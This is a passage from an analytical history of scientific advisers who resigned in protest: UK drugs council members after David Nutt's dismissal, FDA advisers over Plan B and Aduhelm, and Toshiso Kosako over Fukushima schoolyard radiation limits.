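Lord Drayson, the science minister, published a government draft in December. It required ministers to respect advisers' professional status, but it also told the two sides to "work together to reach a shared position" and not to undermine "mutual trust". In its response of 9 February 2010, the council called the wording about a shared position "unacceptable in its present form", because an independent committee has to reach its conclusions without considering whether ministers will like them. It also asked for a rule against prejudging advice, and asked that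 ministers talk to the chair before rejecting advice.

Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010) noted that the final version of the principles, published on 24 March 2010, left out the reference to a shared position. The final version also told ministers not to prejudge advice. These changes were a success for advisers who had stayed and argued, though many scientific bodies outside the council had objected too. But the government kept the clause on mutual trust and did not adopt the scientists' rule against dismissing an adviser for disagreeing. Critics feared that a minister could use the clause to dismiss an adviser as Johnson had dismissed Nutt. Nutt read the text more favourably, saying in a statement to the Science Media Centre that if he understood the principles correctly, the remarks he was dismissed for "would now be acceptable and allowed".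 He asked the government to confirm this.

Taylor resigned within days of publication. Her letter said she was "surprised and dismayed" that the government had overridden senior scientists on the trust clause, and that she lacked confidence in how it would treat the council's advice. John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser, was also surprised, because the council had itself written of reaching "a position of mutual trust" in its response. Taylor thought that trust should be taken for granted and that writing it into the rules invited abuse.

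The clause stayed, and the principles gained some official standing. The Commons science committee had asked in December for them to be added to the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers, and the May 2010 edition included an instruction to "have regard to" them.

The principles resulted mostly from the dismissal and the Royal Society's response to it. Only two members had publicly resigned when the 28 scientists published their text, and Drayson had reportedly already written to the prime minister's office that he was "appalled". The resignations kept the dispute in the news and made it look like a problem for the whole advisory system, but it is hard to say how much they changed the principles.

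### Mephedrone and the empty seat

Mephedrone was a synthetic stimulant, chemically close to amphetamine, that dealers sold legally as plant food. King had started the council's investigation of it and related drugs, the cathinones, in October 2009. When he left, the council closed the group he chaired and passed the work to its technical committee. It had lost several chemists and pharmacologists and had to rely on outside consultants. Although King had resigned, he and two other chemists supplied information for a legal definition broad enough to cover all the cathinones.

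On 29 March 2010 the council recommended putting the cathinones in class B, and Johnson announced a ban the same day. Taylor told Chemistry World that the full council had seen the final report only hours earlier, and that many people already knew what Johnson would announce. Carlin resigned later that week. Unlike the others, he objected to the advice itself, which the government had accepted. In his letter to Johnson, quoted in *New resignation over mephedrone ruling*, he said the members had hardly discussed how a ban would affect young people, and that their decision was "unduly based on media and political pressure". The Home Office called his departure regrettable and said it would not affect the ban.

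Taylor's departure was more awkward for the government because she was the council's only vet, and the 1971 Act required it to have one (Sare 2010, *Mephedrone*). Four of the year's resignations were from statutory positions (annual report). According to Omand's list of members, the Home Office appointed a pharmacist, a chemist and a dentist on Friday 26 March, presumably to fill three of those seats before the mephedrone decision. Taylor resigned that weekend, and the Home Office did not appoint another vet until 7 June.

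Evan Harris, the Liberal Democrat science spokesman, argued that the resignations had left the council unable to give formal advice. The home secretary could not ban a drug without that advice, so if he was right, the ban had no legal basis. Chris Huhne, the party's home affairs spokesman, asked how ministers could be confident that the ban would survive a court challenge (Lib Dem Voice's *Harris and Huhne question legality of Labour's meow meow ban*). The Home Office replied that the council could still fulfil its legal role.

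The argument did not delay the ban on mephedrone, which is still a class B drug. *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2010* (2010) came into force on 16 April and cites the council's recommendation. All the main parties, including Harris's own, supported the ban, so nobody in Parliament had much reason to press the legal point.

Harris's point had some merit, however. Later that year, the council told Omand that it risked lacking a quorum if any one of the required posts fell vacant. If that was right, a single specialist's resignation could have stopped the government from controlling new drugs until it appointed a replacement. Taylor does not seem to have resigned with this in mind. She gave the principles as her reason, though her departure left a legal problem that another adviser might have used deliberately.

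### The protocol that followed

In late 2010 the coalition government proposed removing the list of required fields from the Act. The UK Drug Policy Commission, an independent group, asked the government to reconsider, and critics suspected that ministers wanted a council with fewer scientists. But the council had asked for more flexibility, because it thought a 40-year-old list no longer matched the expertise it needed. Omand accepted this, on condition that ministers published a new list and promised Parliament to keep enough scientists on the council.

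The *Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011* removed the list of specialists the council had to have by law from 15 November 2011, so one resignation can no longer leave a required post empty. The council must still have at least 20 members, so a large enough group could still stop its work by resigning together. The council wanted the change, so it would be too strong to say that the government made it to punish people for resigning. But the events of spring 2010 had shown both the council and the government how much trouble one vacancy could cause.

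Theresa May, the home secretary, announced a working protocol with the council on the same day the change took effect. The protocol is the closest thing to a lasting result of the 2009 resignations, because it turned Johnson's promises to the waiting members into standing rules. The Home Office's *Working Protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council* sets out ministers' agreement not to prejudge advice, to discuss it with the chair before rejecting it, and to write to the council with their reasons before commenting in public. Ministers also aim to respond within three months, and the chair or another member sits on the panel that interviews new members.

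The protocol also met one of Johnson's complaints by requiring the chair to tell ministers about any substantive matter of drugs policy before speaking publicly about it, except where the council is already due to publish. A chair in Nutt's position could still give the lecture but would have to warn the Home Office first. A list of areas of expertise "likely" to be relevant replaced the old requirement for named specialists. The home secretary gives due regard to this list but still makes the final decision on appointments.

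### The council's standing since 2010

Several scientists had predicted that nobody good would serve on the council after the dismissal. John Krebs, a former head of the Food Standards Agency, could not imagine "any reputable scientist" wanting Nutt's job under Johnson. Within eleven weeks Les Iversen, an Oxford pharmacologist and fellow of the Royal Society, had taken it, at first as interim chair. By the end of 2010 Omand found that experts were keen to join, that officials gave the council's advice great weight, and that its relations with ministers were "much improved". These findings came after the principles, the joint statement and a change of government, so they do not show that scientists would have served on the old terms. Taylor thought in spring 2010 that the council carried "a whole lot less credibility" than before, and she may have been right at the time.

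Nutt set up a rival body, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, an early shadow panel like those that former advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency later formed. In 2010 it published a comparison of the harms of legal and illegal drugs, and it gave journalists and politicians a second source of expert opinion. But ministers have no duty to consult it or reply to it. When a peer asked the government to reconsider the drug classes in light of its report, the minister declined.

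The protocol was tested in 2019, when Victoria Atkins, a Home Office minister, blocked the appointment of Niamh Eastwood, who ran the drugs charity Release. An interview panel had thought well of Eastwood, but officials found that she had criticised the department. Alex Stevens, a criminologist on the council, resigned in early October, ten years after Nutt's dismissal. He wrote in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Ten years of 'independence' in drug policy advice* that he left because ministers were choosing advisers who already agreed with them, not because they ignored advice, which they had a democratic right to do. He believed this selection breached the protocol, and said that officials had checked what applicants had written online about Brexit and about the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had wrongly treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants.

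A government spokesperson replied that ministers are responsible for appointments (Home Office, 2019). That was correct under the wording of the protocol, so Stevens had to argue from its spirit. His resignation made the vetting more widely known, but the government conceded nothing in its reply. The council's annual reports still describe the protocol as the basis of its dealings with ministers, though ministers do not always follow it closely. In September 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, apologised for the delay in answering the council's new assessment of mephedrone and the other cathinones (*Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD*, 2026).

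In the article explaining why he had left the council, Stevens also gave one of the better arguments for staying. He credited its 2012 report with widening access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The council had pressed for wider access since at least 2009–10, when it asked for needle exchanges and outreach workers to be able to hold stocks. In 2016 it recommended heroin-assisted treatment, in which doctors prescribe heroin to people whom methadone has not helped, and by 2019 services in Glasgow and Middlesbrough were acting on that recommendation. If the council had collapsed in 2009, it would have done neither, and Nutt's committee, which had no formal route to ministers, would have found both harder.

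Ministers did not always act on advice they had accepted. In 2016 the council advised the government to maintain spending on methadone and similar treatment. The government formally accepted the advice but still oversaw large cuts to treatment budgets, and drug deaths kept rising. Stevens also noticed that the council rarely commented on whether criminal law was the right approach, although the 1971 Act allowed it to, "perhaps for fear of being seen to be 'campaigning'". Johnson had used the same word about Nutt, so the dismissal may have made the remaining members more cautious.

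Many of the members who decided to stay in 2009 had little to do with the later reports. By January 2011, about 16 of the council's 25 members had joined since the dismissal. The earlier members mainly helped by keeping the council above its legal minimum size until the Home Office could recruit replacements, and by getting Johnson's promises in writing while he still needed them to stay.

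## Two American drug approvals: emergency contraception in 2005 and an Alzheimer's drug in 2021

British ministers had to consult the drugs council before banning a drug, so its members had some leverage when they threatened to resign. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, have much less. The FDA can reject a committee's advice and often does not have to seek it. In 2005 the FDA's head of women's health and a former committee member resigned because the agency had not followed its advisers' recommendation to let pharmacies sell an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2021 three advisers resigned because the FDA had approved an Alzheimer's drug that their committee opposed. The critics got most of what they wanted in both disputes, but mainly from senators, a federal court and Medicare, the public insurer for older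 Americans.

### How the FDA uses its committees

A company must convince the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. The agency's own scientists review the evidence and can also consult a committee of outside experts. The committee usually meets in public, hears from the company, FDA staff and members of the public, and votes on questions the staff have written. The FDA considers the result case by case and does not have to follow it, according to *Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The health secretary has the final say over drugs but delegates it to the FDA commissioner, who delegates it to the agency's drug centre and the review offices below it. Officials at each level can overrule the ones below.

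The FDA usually agrees with its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later decisions, which matched the votes 88% of the time. Daval, Teng and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of this agreement reflects the committees' influence, since a committee may persuade the FDA, or may only predict what the FDA was already going to do, or the FDA may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants. Within a year of the vote, the FDA had approved only 8 of the 66 new drugs that committees had voted against. Aaron Kesselheim, one of the study's four authors, was among the advisers who resigned in 2021.

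Resigning is also unlikely to stop a committee from working. According to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, temporary members filled half of the 1,315 places at 88 meetings. If a permanent member leaves, the FDA can fill the place with a temporary member.

### Plan B and the vote of 2003

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive, originally two pills of the synthetic hormone levonorgestrel. It reduces the risk of pregnancy by up to 89% if a woman takes it within 72 hours of sex, and it works better the sooner she takes it. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. Getting a prescription can use up much of the 72 hours. In April 2003, the manufacturer applied to sell it over the counter.

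Two FDA committees considered the application together on 16 December 2003 and voted 23 to 4 to approve it with no age limit. They agreed unanimously that the drug was safe to use without a prescription, and voted 27 to 1 that the company's study of how women used it applied to the wider population, including adolescents. They voted this way even though the commissioner's office had added people to the reproductive health committee for what it called "balance of opinion", and a senior FDA official, Sandra Kweder, testified that many of its candidates were active opponents of abortion. Her testimony appears in federal judge Edward Korman's 2009 judgment in *Tummino v. Torti*, the fullest account of how the FDA handled the drug.

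In January 2004, before the FDA's reviewers had finished, Steven Galson, the acting director of the drug centre, told them that the commissioner's office wanted to refuse the application. He signed the refusal himself in May because the officials who would normally have signed it disagreed with it. He said the company's main study included only 22 people aged 16 or under, too few to show how young teenagers would use the drug. The reviewers answered that other studies had included more than 1,000 girls of that age, and that the FDA had long applied results from older patients to adolescents. GAO found that FDA committees had considered 23 applications for over-the-counter sale between 1994 and 2004, and that Plan B's was the only one the FDA refused after the committees had recommended approval.

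Several officials later testified that the pressure came from above. Kweder said Janet Woodcock, the acting deputy commissioner, had told her that the White House was involved and that many of the administration's constituents would be unhappy if Plan B were sold without a prescription. John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, recalled Galson saying that he felt he had no choice and might lose his job if he did not agree to the refusal.

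The company applied again in July 2004, asking this time to sell Plan B without a prescription only to people aged 16 and over. By January 2005 Galson was ready to approve it for those aged 17 and over. But Lester Crawford, the acting commissioner, took the decision away from him, and the review stopped for seven months.

Two Democratic senators, Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray, could put pressure on Crawford because he needed the Senate to confirm him as permanent commissioner. In June 2005 they placed a hold on his nomination, a device that lets individual senators delay a vote, and said it would last until the FDA decided on Plan B (KFF Health News' *Senate Committee Approves Crawford's FDA Commissioner Nomination*). The health secretary, Michael Leavitt, promised a decision by 1 September, the senators lifted the hold, and the Senate confirmed Crawford in July. On 26 August, Crawford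 announced that the FDA would first consult the public on whether it needed a new regulation to allow the same drug to be sold both with and without a prescription. The FDA already allowed this for nicotine products. The consultation had no fixed end.

### Wood and Davidoff leave

Susan Wood was an official rather than an adviser. She ran the FDA's Office of Women's Health and followed the Plan B review closely but had no part in it. In the FDA's *Oral History Interview with Susan Wood, Ph.D* (2019), she recalled spending the weekend after Crawford's announcement considering her options. She felt unable to defend the decision in public, and she thought that either keeping quiet or becoming a whistleblower inside the agency would be highly stressful. She resigned the following Tuesday and emailed colleagues that she could not support a decision that went against the reviewers' recommendations.

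Wood did not think of her resignation as a protest. As she put it to the interviewer, "I have to step away." She expected a small item in the *Washington Post*, but she heard her name on the radio news while driving home. It became a protest resignation anyway because she gave her reasons and kept giving them. GW Today's *A Principled Stand* (2012), published by the university that later employed her, describes an eight-month speaking tour of 41 cities. Her talks were mostly about how the FDA normally approves drugs and how the Plan B decision had differed. She later wrote that it was better to leave and be able to voice her concerns in public (Wood 2014, in *Inappropriate Obstructions to Access*).

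Frank Davidoff, a former editor of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, had voted for Plan B as a member of the FDA's committee on non-prescription drugs. He considered resigning when the FDA refused the first application in May 2004, but thought he might do more good by staying. He resigned about a month after Wood did. In his letter, he accused the FDA of deciding "so flagrantly on the basis of political influence". The letter is quoted in *Another FDA Expert Resigns in Protest over Plan B Non-Decision*, published by SIECUS, a group that campaigns for sex education.

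There is no sign that staying for another year gave Davidoff any influence over Plan B. His term on the committee had ended earlier in 2005, so by October he had only a consultant's role to give up (BioSpace's *FDA Adviser Resigns Over Plan B Handling*). He had planned to urge committee members to resign but dropped the idea, according to The Tan Sheet's *NDAC Member Resigns Over Plan B; Other Committees Discuss Departures*. The FDA would have found it harder to ignore the resignation of a whole committee than that of one consultant, though nobody knows how many members would have resigned.

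### Why the FDA approved Plan B

Crawford himself resigned on 23 September 2005, two months after the Senate had confirmed him. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Nominee Could Stumble on Issue of 'Morning After' Pill* reported a belief that the Plan B dispute had contributed. But it emerged that he had broken the rules on financial interests, and he later pleaded guilty to charges over shares he had held in companies the FDA regulated. Wood was stunned by his departure but did not think it mattered much to the drug. She believed the decision had come from higher up and that any commissioner would have carried it out.

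The GAO's report, published in November 2005, gave critics an authoritative account of how unusual the refusal had been. But its investigators had started work in September 2004, almost a year before Wood left, and they examined only events up to the first refusal. In October 2005, 62 members of Congress, six of them Republicans, wrote to the FDA calling for approval without further delay. Their letter came after both resignations, but it also followed Crawford's broken promise, which would have angered many of them even without the resignations.

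In March 2006 President Bush nominated Andrew von Eschenbach, the acting commissioner, as Crawford's permanent successor, and Clinton and Murray placed a hold on him too. On 31 July, the day before his confirmation hearing, the FDA announced that it did not need a new regulation after all and was willing to consider sales to adults. The senators called this "far from a 'yes' or 'no' decision" and kept the hold (Murray and Clinton, *Senators Murray and Clinton to Keep Hold on FDA Nominee*, 2006). The FDA approved Plan B without a prescription for women aged 18 and over on 24 August. The senators lifted the hold the same day (California Healthline, *Age Restriction for Contraceptive Should Not Affect State Laws*).

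Korman found that the FDA had twice acted on Plan B only to help an acting commissioner through the Senate. The hold is therefore the best explanation for the 2006 approval. The senators had first used it before anybody resigned, and after Crawford broke his promise they would very likely have used it again even if nobody had resigned. Wood's resignation may have helped them to hold out. She met both senators while von Eschenbach was visiting members of Congress to defend the delay, and her tour kept the subject in the news. GW Today suggested that without her the public might hardly have noticed Crawford's announcement. Wood herself was unsure why the administration gave way. She guessed that after a year of criticism, with few people willing to argue the other side, it decided that the fight "just wasn't worth it".

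Wood and Davidoff had both wanted Plan B available to everyone, as the committee had recommended, and a court eventually brought that about. Campaigners for wider access had sued the FDA in early 2005, before the resignations. In March 2009 Korman ruled that the agency had acted in bad faith and ordered it to lower the age limit to 17 and reconsider whether it needed one. Korman cited Wood's testimony that Galson feared he could not work with the agency's leadership if he resisted the refusal. But Wood's evidence only corroborated what Jenkins had said. Most of the damaging testimony came from Jenkins, Kweder and other officials who had kept their jobs. They had opposed the decision in written reviews at the time, and the lawsuit made those reviews public.

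No prominent official resigned in the last part of the dispute. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to approve a newer one-pill version for all ages, but Kathleen Sebelius became the first health secretary to overrule the agency. Margaret Hamburg, the FDA commissioner, publicly disagreed but stayed in her job. In April 2013 Korman ordered the government to let women of all ages buy emergency contraceptives of this kind without a prescription. The government appealed, but in June the appeals court refused to suspend the order for the two-pill versions. The administration then dropped the appeal and approved the one-pill version for all ages, ten years after the first application. This similar episode ended the same way without a prominent resignation, so the resignations of 2005 were probably not essential to the result.

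### The vote against aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up as plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, which developed it with the Japanese firm Eisai, ran two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. It stopped both in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. It then added about three months of newer data and found that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on a placebo. ENGAGE still showed no benefit. Biogen applied for approval based on EMERGE, arguing that it could explain why ENGAGE had failed.

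The FDA asked its advisory committee on nervous system drugs to review the application in November 2020. Ten of the 11 members who voted said the evidence did not support approval, and the other voted "uncertain". Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation at Harvard, objected at the meeting that a trial stopped early was "half, or even at best two-thirds of a study" (Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*). In the trials, 41% of people who took the drug had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which doctors can monitor with scans.

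On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved it anyway, under the brand name Aduhelm, using its accelerated approval process, which the committee had not discussed. A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients, for example by slowing their memory loss. When a disease is serious and existing treatments are inadequate, accelerated approval lets the FDA accept weaker evidence based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a scan or blood test that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in a later trial. For Aduhelm, the surrogate endpoint was the amount of plaque visible on a brain scan. The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete the confirmatory trial, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*.

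The drug clearly removed plaque, but people disputed whether removing plaque helps patients, and the committee had never voted on that. The FDA had expressly told committee members that it was not using plaque as a surrogate endpoint, as one of them complained in the Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question*. The FDA had therefore overruled the committee and also changed the question after the experts had answered it, without asking them again.

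### Three advisers resign

Two neurologists, Joel Perlmutter of Washington University in St. Louis and David Knopman of the Mayo Clinic, resigned within days, and Kesselheim followed on 10 June. The committee lost a third of its permanent voting members. All three objected to how the FDA had handled the decision, and one complaint was that the agency had "made a mockery" of the committee's role. Kesselheim wrote to Woodcock, by then the acting commissioner, that this was "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He argued that the FDA had switched to accelerated approval at the last minute and had slanted some of its questions to the committee in the drug's favour (WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*).

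Like Davidoff, Kesselheim had stayed after the agency first overruled him. In 2016 he voted against eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA approved it on a surrogate endpoint, and he criticised the approval in a medical journal. Five years later the FDA did much the same with a drug for a far more common disease, so he had some grounds for thinking that open dissent from inside had not worked.

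The FDA replied that Aduhelm's benefits outweighed its risks. Some patients, carers and doctors celebrated, since this was the first new Alzheimer's drug since 2003. They reasonably argued that people with a fatal disease should be able to decide for themselves whether to accept an uncertain treatment. Two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed patients' decline modestly in large, completed trials. The evidence for Aduhelm itself is still weak, but these results make the FDA's use of plaque reduction as a surrogate endpoint look less arbitrary than it did in 2021.

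Six permanent members stayed, including Caleb Alexander, a Johns Hopkins epidemiologist. That July he, two others who had stayed and the three who had resigned published a critique of the approval in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Resigning does not seem to have made the three any freer to criticise the FDA than those who stayed, though it brought them more press coverage.

### Why Aduhelm failed

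The FDA approved aducanumab for anyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only patients at an early stage. A month later, it narrowed the label to people with mild symptoms. Even researchers who welcomed the drug thought the original label was too broad, according to Alzforum's *Fallout Continues After Aducanumab Approval* (2021), a news report for Alzheimer's specialists. The FDA would probably have had to correct the label even if no one had resigned.

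Two House committees opened an inquiry on 25 June 2021, about two weeks after Kesselheim left, citing concerns about both the price and the approval process. The resignations may well have helped prompt it. In December 2022 the committees' staff reported that the FDA's dealings with Biogen had been irregular. The agency had failed to keep proper records of some contacts and had written the main briefing document for the advisory committee jointly with the company. This supported Kesselheim's complaint about slanted questions. Woodcock separately asked for an independent investigation of contacts between FDA officials and Biogen, but she did so after the news site STAT had reported an undocumented meeting between them, so journalists probably had more to do with her request than the advisers did.

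None of this took Aduhelm off the market. Its sales depended on Medicare, because most Alzheimer's patients are over 65 and its list price was about $56,000 a year. By law, Medicare pays for treatments that are "reasonable and necessary", and it can conclude that an FDA-approved drug does not meet that standard. In January 2022 it proposed to cover Aduhelm and similar antibodies only for patients in clinical trials.

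Biogen had by then halved the price to about $28,200, and patient groups lobbied hard for wider coverage. After one of them, the Alliance for Aging Research, held a rally outside the agency that runs Medicare, more than half of the group's scientific advisers resigned in protest. Medicare received a record 10,025 comments on its coverage proposal, and by its count 65% supported the proposal and 7% opposed it. *A review of public comments* found that only about one in ten of the unique comments discussed the FDA's approval of the drug.

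The final decision, on 7 April 2022, kept the limit for drugs with accelerated approval, so Medicare would pay for Aduhelm only in randomised trials. Medicare had never before imposed that condition on a drug. It said nobody had established plaque removal as a reliable sign of benefit, and it worried about harm to older patients with other illnesses. It also said it had not considered the cost, though some researchers did not believe this (Alzforum). Private insurers usually follow Medicare, so very few patients could get the drug outside a trial. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial. It said it wanted to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments, and that safety and effectiveness were not the reasons.

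Medicare's decision would probably have been much the same if all three advisers had stayed. Its reasons were the conflicting trials, the side effects and the doubts about plaque. The 10 votes against approval helped anyone who wanted to challenge the FDA, because they put independent experts on record before the agency decided. The drug's price ensured that Medicare would examine it closely. European and Japanese regulators declined to approve aducanumab in December 2021 (*Conventional Versus New Treatment*). They may have noticed the dispute in the United States, but they found the same trial data inadequate without any resignations from their own committees.

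By resigning, the three advisers publicly accused the FDA of treating its advisers badly. The vote had shown only that the agency disagreed with them, which the law allows. The resignations also drew attention to how the FDA used its committees, which probably helped the House inquiry examine the process as well as the price. As far as anyone can tell, they had little effect on the drug itself.

### The FDA's committees since 2021

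In December 2022 Congress tightened accelerated approval by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Aduhelm was one reason, though Congress was also concerned about cancer drugs whose makers had taken years to finish such trials. The law did not require the agency to follow its advisory committees' advice or to consult them again when it changes the basis for a decision.

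The FDA consulted the nervous system committee on the next two Alzheimer's antibodies. It gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 without a meeting, but asked the committee in June whether a completed trial had confirmed the benefit, and all six voting members said yes. In 2024 the committee supported donanemab by 11 votes to none, and the FDA approved it. In both cases the committee saw the trial results before the FDA gave full approval, which is what the advisers had wanted for Aduhelm. Consulting the committee was also much easier when the FDA could expect a favourable answer.

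The FDA has relied on its committees less over time. The number of meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021, and Daval and colleagues cite a study that found the share of new drugs sent to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Most of that decline came before the Aduhelm dispute, so the resignations cannot explain it. But they did not visibly reverse it, and may have given officials another reason to avoid meetings that could embarrass them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, suggests that the agency uses committees to make its decisions look legitimate and avoids reconvening them before it overrides a negative vote.

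In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs, which he considered redundant. That year the FDA also held several public discussions with panels of experts it had chosen outside the usual advisory committee process. Since 2007 the law has required the agency either to send a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain in writing why it did not, and a short explanation is enough. In 2025 the health secretary dismissed every member of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, but an FDA official who does not want advice on a drug can usually decide not to hold a meeting.

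## The radiation adviser who resigned over Fukushima's schools in 2011

In Japan in 2011, the ministry responsible for a disputed decision changed it four weeks after an adviser resigned over it, whereas the FDA's critics had to wait for senators, a court or Medicare to act. Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety specialist at the University of Tokyo, resigned as special adviser to the cabinet on 29 April over the radiation limit for schoolyards near the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The government had based that limit on a dose 20 times the normal limit for the public. On 27 May the education ministry announced a much lower target. But parents in Fukushima had started campaigning before Kosako left, and the new target made the ministry's concession look larger than it was.

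### The limit for schoolyards

A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do to the body. Japan normally limits the public to 1 mSv a year on top of what people receive from nature and medicine. Nuclear workers may receive up to 20 mSv a year in Germany and 50 in the United States, according to The Irish Times' *Fury over 20-fold increase in 'acceptable' radiation limits in schools*. Doses of this size do not make people ill at the time, but they may slightly raise the risk of cancer years later. Experts disagree about whether that risk disappears below some threshold.

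The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations Japan follows, accepts higher doses after an accident. In 2007 it recommended planning levels of 20 to 100 mSv a year during an emergency, and 1 to 20 mSv for people who go on living in a contaminated area afterwards. Authorities are supposed to pick a level and work to bring doses down. A level of 20 mSv can look strict or lax, because it is the bottom of the emergency band and the top of the later one.

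On 19 April 2011 the education ministry (MEXT) set a provisional standard for Fukushima's schools of "a reference level of 1 to 20 mSv", as translated in the Japan Federation of Bar Associations' *Statement Concerning the Government's "Provisional Guideline for the Utilization of School Buildings"* (2011). Schools needed a figure they could check with a meter, so the ministry converted 20 mSv a year into 3.8 microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert) an hour. It assumed that a child spends 8 hours outdoors and 16 hours in a wooden house every day of the year. The conversion works if the house lets in about 40% of the outdoor radiation, since 3.8 × (8 + 0.4 × 16) × 365 is about 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv.

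Schools with a reading of 3.8 microsieverts per hour or more had to restrict outdoor activities, and the others could use their grounds as usual. Only 13 schools had to impose restrictions. But *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards* (Sekiya, 2026) explains that the government had used the same figure eight days earlier to decide which places to evacuate. Parents could therefore see that the threshold for restricting playgrounds was the same as the one for evacuating the village of Iitate.

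### Kosako's statement and the government's reply

Prime Minister Naoto Kan appointed Kosako on 16 March, five days after the earthquake and tsunami that wrecked the plant. He was an individual adviser, so his departure would not leave a statutory seat empty. He worked with Seiki Soramoto, a former student and a member of parliament for the governing party, who had recommended him for the post.

Kosako announced his resignation at a tearful press conference in a parliamentary office building. His statement, translated in *20 Millisieverts for Children and Kosako Toshiso's Resignation* (2012), covered much more than schools. He accused the government of neglecting its own emergency laws and manuals, and of a "whack-a-mole" approach to policy. He complained that officials had failed to properly use SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts where fallout will drift, or to publish its results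 promptly. He also complained that the Radiation Council, which advises on dose limits, had hurriedly approved a new limit for emergency workers by email, although it had recommended a different one after years of discussion.

He thought schools should follow the normal limit of 1 mSv a year, or 5 mSv in exceptional cases. He could accept 10 mSv for a few months if the government warned the public and took special precautions. He pointed out that very few of Japan's 84,000 radiation workers received 20 mSv in a year, and said he could not accept that dose for young children, "not only from my scholarly viewpoint but also from my humanistic beliefs".

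Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, replied the next morning that Kosako's criticism rested on "misconception or misunderstanding". According to the transcript published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011), he said the government had never meant children to receive anything like 20 mSv. He argued that no child would spend eight hours a day in a schoolyard, that radiation inside the school buildings was about a tenth of the level outside, and that readings at 11 of the 13 restricted schools had already fallen below 3.8 microsieverts per hour. He also said that Kosako had submitted his letter suddenly, a day before he was due to meet Kan, and that the government had not thought it appropriate to persuade him to stay.

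Kosako objected to 20 mSv as the benchmark, but Edano answered with the doses he expected. Early measurements supported Edano on the doses. Dosimeters at 54 schools and day-care centres recorded an average equivalent to 0.35 mSv over a school year of 200 eight-hour days, ranging from 0.05 to 1.49 mSv, according to MEXT (2011). But those figures excluded exposure outside school hours, and a ministry official admitted to parents on 2 May that the ministry had made no assumptions about the risk from contaminated food.

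Edano's other claim, that experts generally agreed with the guideline, was weaker. At the same meeting on 2 May, an official of the Nuclear Safety Commission, the government's main source of advice on the subject, said, "We have not approved the standard of 20 millisieverts of radiation." The ministry's official, sitting alongside, grimaced, according to Yamamoto (2011) in *20-millisievert standard*.

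The government's inquiry later confirmed some of Kosako's other complaints. The interim report's chapter *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* records that the Radiation Council agreed by email in one hour on 16 March to a limit of 250 mSv for government employees doing emergency work. The final report found that the SPEEDI forecasts would have helped in deciding which way to evacuate people, but that none of the agencies used them for that or considered publishing them.

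### Why Kosako was hard to dismiss

Kosako had no record of opposing the government on radiation. From 2003 he had testified for the state when atomic bomb survivors sued to widen the official definition of bomb-related illness, supporting the government's position that many of their conditions had nothing to do with the bombs. In a memoir, Kosako (2018) recalled that he had also spent 12 years on an ICRP committee and helped to re-estimate the doses received in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

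Kosako's objection was more informative because it went against his usual position. An anti-nuclear campaigner who objected to 20 mSv might well have objected to 5 mSv too. Kosako had told courts that radiation caused fewer illnesses than the survivors believed, so he would normally be expected to tolerate a higher limit. His objection suggested that even the government's usual allies would not defend 20 mSv. Ministers would also have found it difficult to call him a campaigner, as Alan Johnson had called David Nutt. Edano instead said that Kosako had misunderstood, and described him as mainly a specialist in nuclear reactors, though Kosako had led Japan's professional society for radiation protection.

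Yamamoto found that residents of the contaminated areas took Kosako's resignation as confirmation of their fears. They reasoned that he was a prominent expert in radiation safety, "so it must be dangerous after all". This suggests that his professional standing mattered. It is less clear how many knew about the court cases.

Kosako's scientific record made his criticism harder to dismiss, but his link to Soramoto gave Kan's supporters a reason to doubt his motives. On 12 May Soramoto and another member of parliament submitted a written request for a review of the 20 mSv standard. Some politicians saw this and the resignation as part of an attempt by a rival faction of the governing party to oust Kan.

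### From the petition to the notice of 27 May

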